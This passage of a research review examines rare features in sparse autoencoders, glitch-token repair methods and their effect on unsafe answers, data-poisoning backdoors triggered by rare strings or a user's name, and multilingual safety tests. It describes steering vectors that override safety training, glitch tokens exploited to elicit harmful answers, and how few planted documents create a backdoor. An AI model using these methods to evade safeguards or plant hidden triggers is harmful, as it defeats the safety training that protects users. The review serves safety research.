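An entry is *rare* if few inputs activate it and *dead* if none do in a large sample. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of 10 million tokens. An entry that activates once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not activating in a sample of 10 million, so some entries that look dead are only very rare.

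Researchers often call dictionary entries "features" too, but a dead entry is unused space in the tool and isn't evidence about the model. Many designs try to revive dead entries by training them on whatever the other entries failed to reconstruct. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, reviving entries shows that more of the dictionary is in use, but not that the revived entries match features of the model.

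An entry can also fire less often than its concept appears. In *feature absorption*, a specific entry suppresses a more general one. For example, an entry for dogs might not fire whenever an entry for golden retrievers does, so counting how often the dog entry fires would make dogs seem rarer than they are. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce feature absorption.

### Concept frequency and dictionary size

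Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the entries were dead, respectively, so the largest dictionary had only about 12 million live entries.

The team wanted to know why some concepts had an entry and others didn't. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Elements whose names occurred often almost always had an entry, and those whose names were rare did not. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts.

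As a rule of thumb, a concept had an even chance of getting its own entry in a dictionary with *N* live entries if its frequency was slightly below 1/*N*. By this rule, finding an entry for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live entries. If the autoencoder also needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

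Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoders' training data or Sonnet's pretraining data mattered, because the two were very similar. A concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other.

A missing entry also doesn't mean the model lacks the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. The model may represent some concepts by combining others. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together are enough to identify New York City.

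### How much text activates the entries

Even when an entry exists, researchers can study it only if some text activates it. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, drew random sets of prompts of increasing size and recorded the share of entries that fired at least once. They did this for five autoencoders from two models. For several autoencoders at a model's first layer, the share passed 99% with about 16,000 prompts. (The paper gives the number as 2¹⁴, which is 16,384, but rounds it to 8,000.)

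At deeper layers, the share was lower for a similar number of prompts. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that some entries are rare or effectively dead. The type of feature probably matters too. Early layers mostly represent the tokens themselves, and a few thousand prompts contain most common tokens. Later layers also represent meanings that depend on context, such as sarcasm or a bug in a program, and many of these are rare in general text.

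Larger dictionaries are harder to cover. Joshi and colleagues found that a standard set of 200 short Wikipedia passages activated 72% of the entries in a GPT-2 dictionary of about 32,000, and 39% in one of about 128,000. The larger dictionary still had more active entries, roughly 50,000 compared with 23,000. A low share can therefore reflect a more detailed dictionary, so percentages from different autoencoders are not directly comparable.

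A single activation is also weak evidence of what an entry stands for. Joshi and colleagues ignored any entry that fewer than 20 prompts activated because, with so few activations, they could not distinguish a real preference for a topic from noise. This rule was sensible for steering a model towards medical, financial or legal topics, but an audit for undertrained regions could not use it, because it discards the entries the audit is meant to find.

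### Good reconstruction, unstable features

Developers usually judge an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations, but good reconstruction is weak evidence that it has found the right features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. To test reconstruction, they put the reconstructed activations back into the language model and checked how well it still predicted text. The versions trained on 25 and 50 million tokens generally came very close to those trained on 500 million, and even the versions trained on 5 million were only modestly worse.

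The entries themselves took much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues paired each entry with its closest counterpart in the full version, once by comparing encoders and once by comparing decoders. If both comparisons picked the same partner, the entry had a consistent counterpart. For a strict match, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) also had to exceed 0.7 in both. These are the results for two designs on Gemma-2-2B:

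| Design | Training tokens | Consistent counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the basic design above) | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK (a variant of TopK) | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

An entry and its counterpart can respond to very different things. In one pair, the entry from the small version responded to the word "average" and nearby statistics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical formatting.

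Rare features probably account for part of the delay. A feature that fires once in a million tokens appears about five times in 5 million tokens and 500 times in 500 million. But more data cannot guarantee that two autoencoders will agree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that they will converge on the same entries if, among other conditions, only one set of entries minimises the loss. Nobody knows whether real activations meet that condition. The team also cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on identical data learned substantially different entries because they started from different random numbers.

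### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check an autoencoder's dictionary against. Researchers instead invent some features, mix them into artificial activations and test whether an autoencoder can recover them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 random directions into activations of 100 numbers. When every direction was equally common, a TopK sparse autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. They then varied the frequencies from about one in 16 to one in 316,000, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real models. TopK recovered only 43% of the directions, and three other designs recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. Yet all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, a respectable reconstruction score.

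The drop from 99.9% to 43% is good evidence that rarity itself is a problem, because the design, the dictionary size and the average number of active features stayed the same. The other three designs are less informative, since they recovered almost nothing even when all the directions were equally common.

Other tests have found that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without recovering all the underlying features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on features that tend to occur together. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the autoencoders recovered the full set of features. In theoretical work, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that features which overlap heavily with others can shrink or vanish in the reconstruction, so the entry that looks most active may not represent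 the feature that is most active.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic benchmark of 16,384 features, some of which depend on others as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". It scores how well each autoencoder entry detects its closest feature by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best autoencoder design reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the autoencoders failed to extract some information that was available in the activations. The benchmark is also a fairly easy test of rare features, because its base frequencies only go down to one in 2,000.

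Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, explain why rare features take so long to learn. An entry's direction improves only when the entry is active, so its average update is proportional to the share of inputs in which it is active. With ordinary gradient descent, an entry that is active once in 100,000 inputs therefore takes 1,000 times as long to remove the same fraction of its error as one that is active once in 100. The training procedure that most autoencoders use reduces this ratio, but under simplifying assumptions the new ratio is at least the square root of the original, or about 32 in this example.

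Vafaii and colleagues designed an autoencoder that divides out the frequency, so that rare and common entries learn at similar rates. On the SynthSAEBench data, it detected the rarest quarter of features better than the designs they compared it with. It needs more computation for each input, and it cannot learn a feature that never occurs in its training text.

### A gap in the tool or in the model

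An autoencoder trained on ordinary text is itself undertrained on rare features. If its dictionary has no entry for a concept, the language model may never have learned the concept, or the autoencoder may have missed it. These two explanations are easy to confuse because the language model and the autoencoder learn from similar text.

One way to tell whether a feature is missing from the model or only from the autoencoder is to train a new autoencoder on the same model with different text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) did this for Google's Gemma 2 models with about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. The new autoencoders explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose ones of the same size, and had entries for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. The language models had not changed, so they must already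 have contained what the new autoencoders captured and the general-purpose ones missed.

The problem also occurs in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tried to match entries from an image model to labelled concepts. None of the four images retrieved for a rare label, birds with purple underparts, showed the right colour.

A specialised autoencoder may still produce entries that look meaningful but don't match anything the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near random values. Their entries scored 0.87 on how well a language model could describe them, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the feature.

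Researchers can confirm that a model knows something by asking it directly or by training a classifier. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to list the London boroughs, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a classifier on labelled examples. But both methods require someone to name the concept first, so they are of little help in finding a neglected feature that nobody has thought of.

### Activity that autoencoders leave unexplained

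The part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct, *x* − *x̂*, could contain some of the missing features. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined this remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and tried to predict it from the original activation with a linear formula, which adds up the activation's numbers using fixed weights. Depending on the autoencoder, the formula predicted 15% to 72% of the remainder and 70% to 95% of the variation in its size.

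The predictable part probably contains features that the autoencoder has not learned. If a feature is a direction, a linear formula can calculate its strength from the activation, even if the dictionary has no entry for it. As expected, the predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow. It was also smaller for the medical autoencoders that O'Neill and colleagues trained.

Part of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error cannot be predicted linearly from the model's activations. At the middle layers, the size of this part hardly changed as dictionaries grew, with the number of active entries held constant. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on it, the entries were harder to interpret. Leaving it out harmed text prediction in proportion to its size. Some of what a model computes may therefore not consist of sparse directions, in which case a larger dictionary would not reveal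 it.

Larger autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. However, these measurements used about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would probably not appear in that sample, so the results do not show how much of a model's activity the autoencoders fail to explain on unusual inputs.

### Searching for directions that change behaviour

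Another approach uses *steering vectors* instead of a dictionary. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They usually build one for a behaviour they already have in mind, such as honesty. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) instead searched for vectors that have a large effect on the model, without choosing the effect in advance.

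One method adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts its direction to maximise the change in activations at a later layer. If the vector is too short, it has no effect, and if it is too long, the model produces nonsense. At a suitable length, random vectors usually just make the model rephrase its answer, whereas the vectors found by the search can change what it does. Using a single prompt, the method found vectors that overrode safety training, triggered hidden behaviours that had been deliberately trained into a model, and revealed abilities the model did not normally show.

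This search could help locate undertrained regions because it can find directions that are rare in text as easily as common ones, provided they have a large effect later in the model.

*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) describes a successor called Deep Causal Transcoding, which looks for many vectors at once. It approximates the later change as a sum of terms of the form

α (exp(*v* · θ) − 1) *u*

Each term pairs an early direction *v* with a later direction *u*. If θ points along *v*, the model's later activity moves along *u*, and the effect grows quickly as θ gets longer. Once the method has fitted the sum, each *v* can serve as a steering vector.

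It is unclear whether each vector corresponds to a distinct feature. A follow-up from 2024, *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, started with one vector that made a model write code and found hundreds of others with much the same effect, all at right angles to each other. This should not happen if each behaviour had a single direction. The number of vectors a search finds is a poor guide to the number of hidden behaviours.

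Many behaviours may not correspond to any single direction. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* trained 20 small sets of additional weights to push a version of Qwen1.5 towards new behaviours, and only five of them matched a single, interpretable direction.

### Directions that no input produces

A serious objection to these searches is that they may find states the model never enters. Text can produce only some of the possible activations, and adding a vector directly to a layer can produce others. If no input can produce a state, odd behaviour there poses no risk to people using the model through an ordinary chat interface, although someone with the weights could still exploit it.

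One reply is that a vector of a few thousand numbers cannot contain much knowledge, so if adding it makes a model write working code, the model must already have had that ability. This is a good argument for hidden abilities but a weaker one for safety failures, because a model needs no new knowledge to stop refusing. The vector might cancel the signal that normally leads to a refusal, in a way that no prompt could.

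*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a way to test the objection. The method first builds a vector for a known behaviour, for example by subtracting a model's average activation on English prompts from its average on matching German ones. It then records the activations that this vector causes and searches for a string of tokens that produces the same activations when added to the end of a prompt. The project began with Turkish but switched to German because the model knew too little Turkish, and steering cannot supply knowledge that a model did not learn in pretraining.

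Finding such a string would show that an input can reach the state, though the string might be gibberish no user would type. A failed search would prove little, because no search can try every string. Vectors for speaking German are an easy case, since German text exists. A better test of the objection would use the vectors Mack and Turner found that override safety training.

### Rare features and unsafe behaviour

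No study cited here links a rare feature to unsafe behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found features in Sonnet that relate to deception, power-seeking, bias and dangerous content, and changing their strength altered what the model wrote. Forcing a feature for addition to be active also made Sonnet give 3 as the result of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. But the team did not test whether the safety-related features were rare, or whether rarity made them more dangerous. They also warned of a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying".

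Mack and Turner's results come closer because their vectors did override safety training, but nothing shows that these directions were rare in training. Developers repeatedly train models to refuse, so a vector that switches refusal off may act on one of the better-trained parts of the model.

Sonnet's dictionaries were built from text that resembled its pretraining data, so a concept that is rare in them probably marks a pretraining gap. Like token embeddings, such a dictionary would not reveal a post-training gap, because a feature that was common in pretraining would look normal even if it was rare in post-training.

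A direct test would count how often each dictionary entry fires on post-training data, which is the idea behind a measure called Feature Activation Coverage. Researchers would then collect real inputs that activate the entries that rarely fired, along with inputs on similar topics that activate entries safety training covered well, and compare how often the model responds unsafely to each group. They could do this today for features that are common in ordinary text. If a feature is rare there too, the dictionary may not have an entry for it.

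## Experiments that repair glitch tokens and measure unsafe answers

Embedding measurements and repetition tests can show which tokens correlate with failures, but a repair can show that a token causes one. Suppose a model fails on a request, and someone replaces one token with other tokens that spell exactly the same text. If the model then succeeds, the original token caused the failure, because nothing else in the input changed.

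In the GlitchPatch study, Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a glitch token. A model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but when asked about "fort awesome", which consists of normal tokens, it described a library of icons. The model also gave the relevant answer when "fortawesome" was split into normal tokens.

A successful repair doesn't show why the entry was faulty. Splitting a token into smaller pieces reveals more of its letters, so it can improve spelling and counting even if training covered that token well.

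### Why deleting merge rules backfires

Tang and colleagues tried repairing Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B by stopping the tokenizer from building glitch tokens. They deleted the last merge rule of each glitch token, so the model received the two pieces that the rule would have joined.

This fixed 37% of Llama's glitch tokens and 41% of Qwen's, but it broke more tokens than it fixed. In Llama, about 8,100 glitch tokens started passing the tests and about 10,300 normal tokens started failing them. The new failures were longer tokens that BPE builds from a glitch token, as it builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure".

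Splitting the glitch tokens into progressively smaller pieces didn't consistently raise the fix rate. Llama's rate went from 37% to 33% and then 38%, while Qwen's went from 41% to 44% and then 39%. Each further split did more damage to normal tokens in both models. A good repair therefore has to choose the pieces separately for each glitch token, without changing the merge rules.

### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

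GlitchPatch does most of its processing before anyone uses the model. For each glitch token, it looks for equivalent spellings, which are sequences of other tokens that decode to the same bytes. Every token in a sequence must have passed the repetition, spelling and counting tests. The sequence doesn't have to follow the merge rules, so a glitch token often has many equivalent spellings.

GlitchPatch first ranks the spellings with a cheap score. It tries each token, and each pair of neighbouring tokens, on three extra prompts and records the share that the model fails. The score is

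*J* = (sum of the tokens' failure rates) + 0.5 × (sum of the pairs' failure rates) + 0.02 × (number of added tokens)

and lower is better. Suppose a spelling has two tokens, one of which fails a third of its prompts, and the pair fails a third as well. Its score is 0.33 + 0.17 + 0.02 = 0.52. A spelling with three tokens and no failures scores only 0.04, so it ranks higher despite being longer.

The eight best spellings then go through a fuller test. Each must pass three check prompts, one for each task. GlitchPatch compares those that pass with the original token on 12 more prompts:

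*U* = fixed / 12 − 2 × (broken / passed before) − 0.02 × (number of added tokens / 8)

Here "fixed" is the number of prompts on which the original token failed and the spelling succeeds, "broken" is the number on which the reverse happens, and "passed before" is the number on which the original token succeeded. Suppose the original token succeeded on 4 prompts. A three-token spelling that fixes seven prompts and breaks one scores 0.58 − 0.50 − 0.005, or about 0.08. A two-token spelling that fixes five and breaks none scores 0.41, so GlitchPatch prefers it. If no spelling scores above 0.05, GlitchPatch keeps the original token.

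The winning candidate must also pass four prompts that weren't used to choose it. If it fails any of them, GlitchPatch keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up, because trying one candidate after another would make these prompts part of the selection.

When the model is in use, the tokenizer runs as usual. GlitchPatch then checks each token's ID against its table of replacements and swaps the IDs of listed glitch tokens. The tokenizer can still use "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure", because GlitchPatch replaces "rastructure" only if it appears in the tokenizer's final output.

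### How much the swap repairs

GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens across ten models, ranging from 80.5% in the smaller Gemma 4 model to 91.0% in Llama 3.1 70B. The share of the vocabulary that failed at least one test fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal token stopped working, which follows from the design because GlitchPatch never changes a normal token's ID.

The final tests used new wording but the same three tasks that GlitchPatch had used to select its spellings, so the results probably overstate how well it works. Tang and colleagues got better evidence from other tasks, using 2,000 glitch tokens drawn at random for each of five models. They asked the models questions about things whose names contained the tokens, had them copy whole sentences, and had them complete code that used the tokens as names. GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. The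 vocabulary entries therefore caused a large share of the errors, though about a third of the answers were still wrong.

Whether splitting a glitch token repairs it depends heavily on the pieces chosen. Splitting every glitch token into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54% of them in the three models that Tang and colleagues tried. In Qwen3.8, 5% of glitch tokens have no usable equivalent spelling, mainly because they are single bytes or other very short units.

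### Repairs inside the model

Three earlier methods change the model instead of its input. One of them, GlitchProber, corrects the model's neuron activity when a glitch token appears in the input. Zhang and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that are active for more than 99% of normal tokens, and for others that are active for none. GlitchProber boosts the first group and damps the second in a band of later layers, such as layers 19 to 28 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B. In its developers' own tests on five models, it repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens.

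Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, used training instead of fixed corrections. They added a small set of new weights to the MLP in similar layers, equal to less than 0.1% of the model. If *W* is one of the model's original tables of weights, the repaired model uses

*W* + λ (α / *r*) *AB*

where *A* and *B* are small trained tables, *r* sets their size and α scales their effect. The switch λ is 1 if the input contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so other inputs go through the original model.

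GlitchCleaner repaired an average of 86.88% of glitch tokens in five models. But Fan and colleagues trained the new weights on the repetition prompts they had used to find the glitch tokens, paired with the correct answers. They attribute the success to the tokens' lack of training. That may be right, but a model could also learn such answers for a well-trained token.

GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security, blends a glitch token's embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbouring tokens, without any training. This makes the token more like familiar input but adds no information about how to spell it.

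Tang and colleagues compared all four methods in the GlitchPatch study:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed (average of ten models) | Normal tokens broken (total, of about 1.6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch | The token IDs that the model reads | 85.10% | 0 |
| GlitchCleaner | Extra weights in later layers | 70.73% | 713 |
| GlitchEdit | The glitch token's embedding | 58.39% | 182 |
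| GlitchProber | Activity in later layers | 24.63% | 382 |

GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner did worse in this comparison than in their developers' tests. The comparison used mostly newer models and different prompts, and Tang and colleagues had to adapt the rival methods themselves. Any of these differences could have lowered the scores. The broad definition of a glitch token does not explain the drop, since even among tokens that failed repetition, GlitchCleaner fixed only 68.3% and GlitchProber 22.9%.

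Ordinary fine-tuning can do much more harm. Zhang and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 3,000 repetition examples. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, no better than guessing among four options. Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned this model on repetition and saw a drop of only four points, so the damage depends heavily on how the model is fine-tuned.

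### Unsafe answers before and after repair

Tang and colleagues also tested whether repair makes models safer. For each of three models, they prepared 1,000 harmful requests, each containing a glitch token drawn at random from those the model had failed on. GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, judged the answers. On a sample of 100, it agreed with two human annotators 93% of the time. These are the unsafe rates:

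| Model | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 19.6% | 14.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 15.8% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 21.2% | 15.6% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

The USENIX study reports a much larger effect. Across the models it evaluated, the average unsafe rate fell from 96.36% to 2.87% after repair with GlitchEdit. The results probably differ mainly because the two experiments had different purposes. The GlitchPatch study drew its tokens at random, so 23.4% describes a typical glitch token. In the USENIX study, Tang and colleagues set out to exploit the tokens, so 96.36% is closer to the success rate of a deliberate attack. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users get unsafe answers, because every request in these tests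 was harmful and contained a glitch token.

A method can fix more glitch tokens and still remove fewer unsafe answers. GlitchCleaner fixed 73% of the glitch tokens in the three models but removed only a third of the unsafe answers, while GlitchEdit fixed 60% of the tokens and removed 62% of the unsafe answers. Tang and colleagues note that GlitchEdit targets unsafe behaviour directly.

Where each method acts may also matter. GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch change the model's input, and both removed most of the unsafe answers. GlitchCleaner and GlitchProber act only in later layers, and both removed a much smaller share of unsafe answers than of token failures. If earlier layers determine whether the model refuses, a later correction could restore its ability to copy a string without changing whether it refuses. This is only a possibility, because the evidence covers just four methods and three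 models.

### The missing controls

To show that a glitch token makes a model less safe, researchers need to compare the model's answers to the same requests with and without the token. The GlitchPatch study doesn't report how the models answered without glitch tokens, and neither does the abstract of the USENIX study. The models might have given some of the answers counted in the 23.4% even without glitch tokens.

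The repaired requests partly fill this gap. Their text is identical to that of the originals, byte for byte, and only the token IDs differ, so the wording can't explain the drop in the unsafe rate from 23.4% to 6.1%. Successful replacement may have a larger effect than this, since some glitch tokens had no replacement and their requests went in unchanged. In Qwen3.8, about 10.8% of glitch tokens had no replacement. If their requests kept the original unsafe rate of 22.1%, the rate for the rest must have been about 2.8%.

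But replacing a glitch token also changes how many tokens the string has and how familiar the sequence is to the model. The merge-rule experiment showed that an unusual split can make a model fail on a word it otherwise handles well. A control experiment would split *normal* tokens in harmful requests in the same way. If the unsafe rate fell there too, the benefit would come from the splitting and not from removing the glitch token.

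Another control is a string that is rare in conversation but well trained, such as the Latin name of a beetle. Any odd insertion makes a request less like the examples in safety training. If the Latin name raised the rate of unsafe answers as much as a glitch token did, the problem would be unusual requests in general.

This control is more important because Tang and colleagues report in the USENIX study that the safety risks carried over to models with other tokenizers, and to commercial and moderation systems. (They informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.) A string that is a single token in one vocabulary is often several ordinary tokens in another. If the string still leads to unsafe answers in a model with the second vocabulary, a badly trained vocabulary entry can't be the whole explanation, unless that vocabulary contains the same bad entry.

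The results also mix very different kinds of tokens. In the three models, between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens had failed only the counting task, and many of those are probably well trained. The average of 23.4% could combine a very high rate for severely undertrained tokens with a normal rate for the others. Sorting the answers by the length or direction of each token's embedding would test this with little extra work.

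### Harmful aims or degraded processing

Even with perfect controls, an unsafe answer to a harmful request would be weak evidence of a harmful aim, because the model was doing what the user asked. Harm that nobody asked for, such as sabotaged code in reply to an innocent request, would be much more worrying. Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into innocent questions, sentences and code, but scored only whether the model handled them correctly.

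The results fit degraded processing better than a hidden aim. The tokens were drawn at random from thousands of unrelated strings, and training seems unlikely to have attached the same aim to all of them. A disturbance inside the model is a simpler explanation. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that small shifts in internal activity can trigger unsafe answers in models trained to be safe, and a glitch token could plausibly cause such a shift.

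If so, the disturbance is selective. In another GlitchPatch experiment, Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into ordinary sentences and asked about the other words. Three models averaged 89.4% before repair and 89.3% after, so the tokens had hardly affected how well the models understood the surrounding words. Repair did make the next 32 tokens slightly easier to predict, lowering the loss by an average of 3.8% across ten models.

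A model can therefore fail to recognise a glitch token and still understand the harmful request around it. Safety training probably never covered that combination. In these tests, glitch tokens seem to have disrupted refusal more easily than comprehension. But the unsafe rate doesn't measure how accurate or useful the harmful answers were, so the practical danger is still unclear.

### How few examples it takes to train a rare string

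A glitch token's effects are erratic because the model learned so little about it in training. But research on data poisoning shows that it would take little training to attach a particular behaviour to a string. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100.

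The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more planted documents. A likely reason is that the clean text hardly ever contained the trigger, so it didn't teach the model a different response to it. In the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in safety training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on data that included planted examples of compliance with harmful requests. The number of planted examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, whatever their share of the data. The models still refused when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar-looking string. The glitch-token experiments would benefit from both comparisons, because together they show that the particular string matters, not just the presence of something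 odd.

These backdoors slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned versions of Pythia 6.9B on clean text. The rate depended on how the researchers had planted the backdoor.

None of this proves that undertrained tokens acquire harmful behaviour by accident. An attacker's documents all train the model to do the same thing, whereas a few hundred scraped web pages that happen to share an odd string usually don't. But if a string appears in only a few hundred documents, those documents can determine what the model does with it. GPT-3's association of " petertodd" with Bitcoin may be a harmless example.

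Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of Qwen3-8B always to answer in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned another copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and it never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

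Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. If every training example is a number list for Michael, the model can attribute the trait to number lists in general, and it then has no reason to show the trait in ordinary conversation. Once it also sees number lists without the trait, only the name is left to explain the difference. In their simple statistical model, the share of the trait that the name triggers is

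*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

where *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. The formula also implies that clean data can't make up for too few poisoned examples, and in the experiment Qwen3-8B needed about 500.

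The same effect occurred with misaligned behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading script, each with a system prompt that asked for the cheating. With only those examples, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When 80% of the examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7% under that prompt but stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary system prompt.

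The language-model experiments only fine-tuned two small models, and "Michael" is a common string, so the result is more relevant to post-training gaps than to undertrained tokens. Pretraining had covered the name thoroughly, so its embedding would look normal, but in the fine-tuning data it appeared only beside the planted trait. When the lists came from a misaligned model instead of a German-speaking one, the rate of misaligned answers to prompts that mentioned Michael peaked at 33.6%. A safety evaluation would detect this only if some of its prompts included the name.

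## Safety in languages and text formats that training covered thinly

A language becomes a post-training gap if pretraining data includes plenty of it but the model is trained on hardly any refusals in that language. This can easily happen, because developers usually train and test safeguards in English first, as Dahir notes in *SomaliBench Eval* (2026). Text formats can have the same problem, and Opus 5's replies to unfinished messages may be an example.

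Pretraining data may also contain little of a language, in which case the model may produce nonsense instead of a refusal. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that the model is either dangerous or incompetent in that language. A safety test also needs harmless requests, because a model that refused everything in Somali would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful ones.

### Ten languages tested by government institutes

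One of the broader comparisons began in early 2025 with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues' *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. A third model judged the answers, and human annotators checked its judgements and made the final decisions.

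An answer counted as acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but Vij and colleagues don't say which model is which. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, though all were within roughly 10 to 15% of it. These figures can't be converted into rates of unsafe answers, because irrelevant answers also counted as unacceptable.

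The weakest results didn't always come from the languages with the least training text. In the jailbreak category, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, even though Japanese has vastly more text online than Kiswahili. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category.

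Meaningless or invented answers followed the expected pattern more closely than unsafe answers did, and were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. So the amount of training text seems to predict whether a model makes sense in a language better than it predicts whether the model is safe. The evidence is fairly thin, though, since the results come from a single run per language.

### Refusals and nonsense in Somali

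Dahir's study separates unsafe answers from nonsense more clearly. Dahir gave four small open models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, with the same English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the answers into refusals, compliance and unclear output. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, labelled the 34 of 800 answers that Claude declined to judge and scored the models on 50 harmless Somali requests.

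| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |

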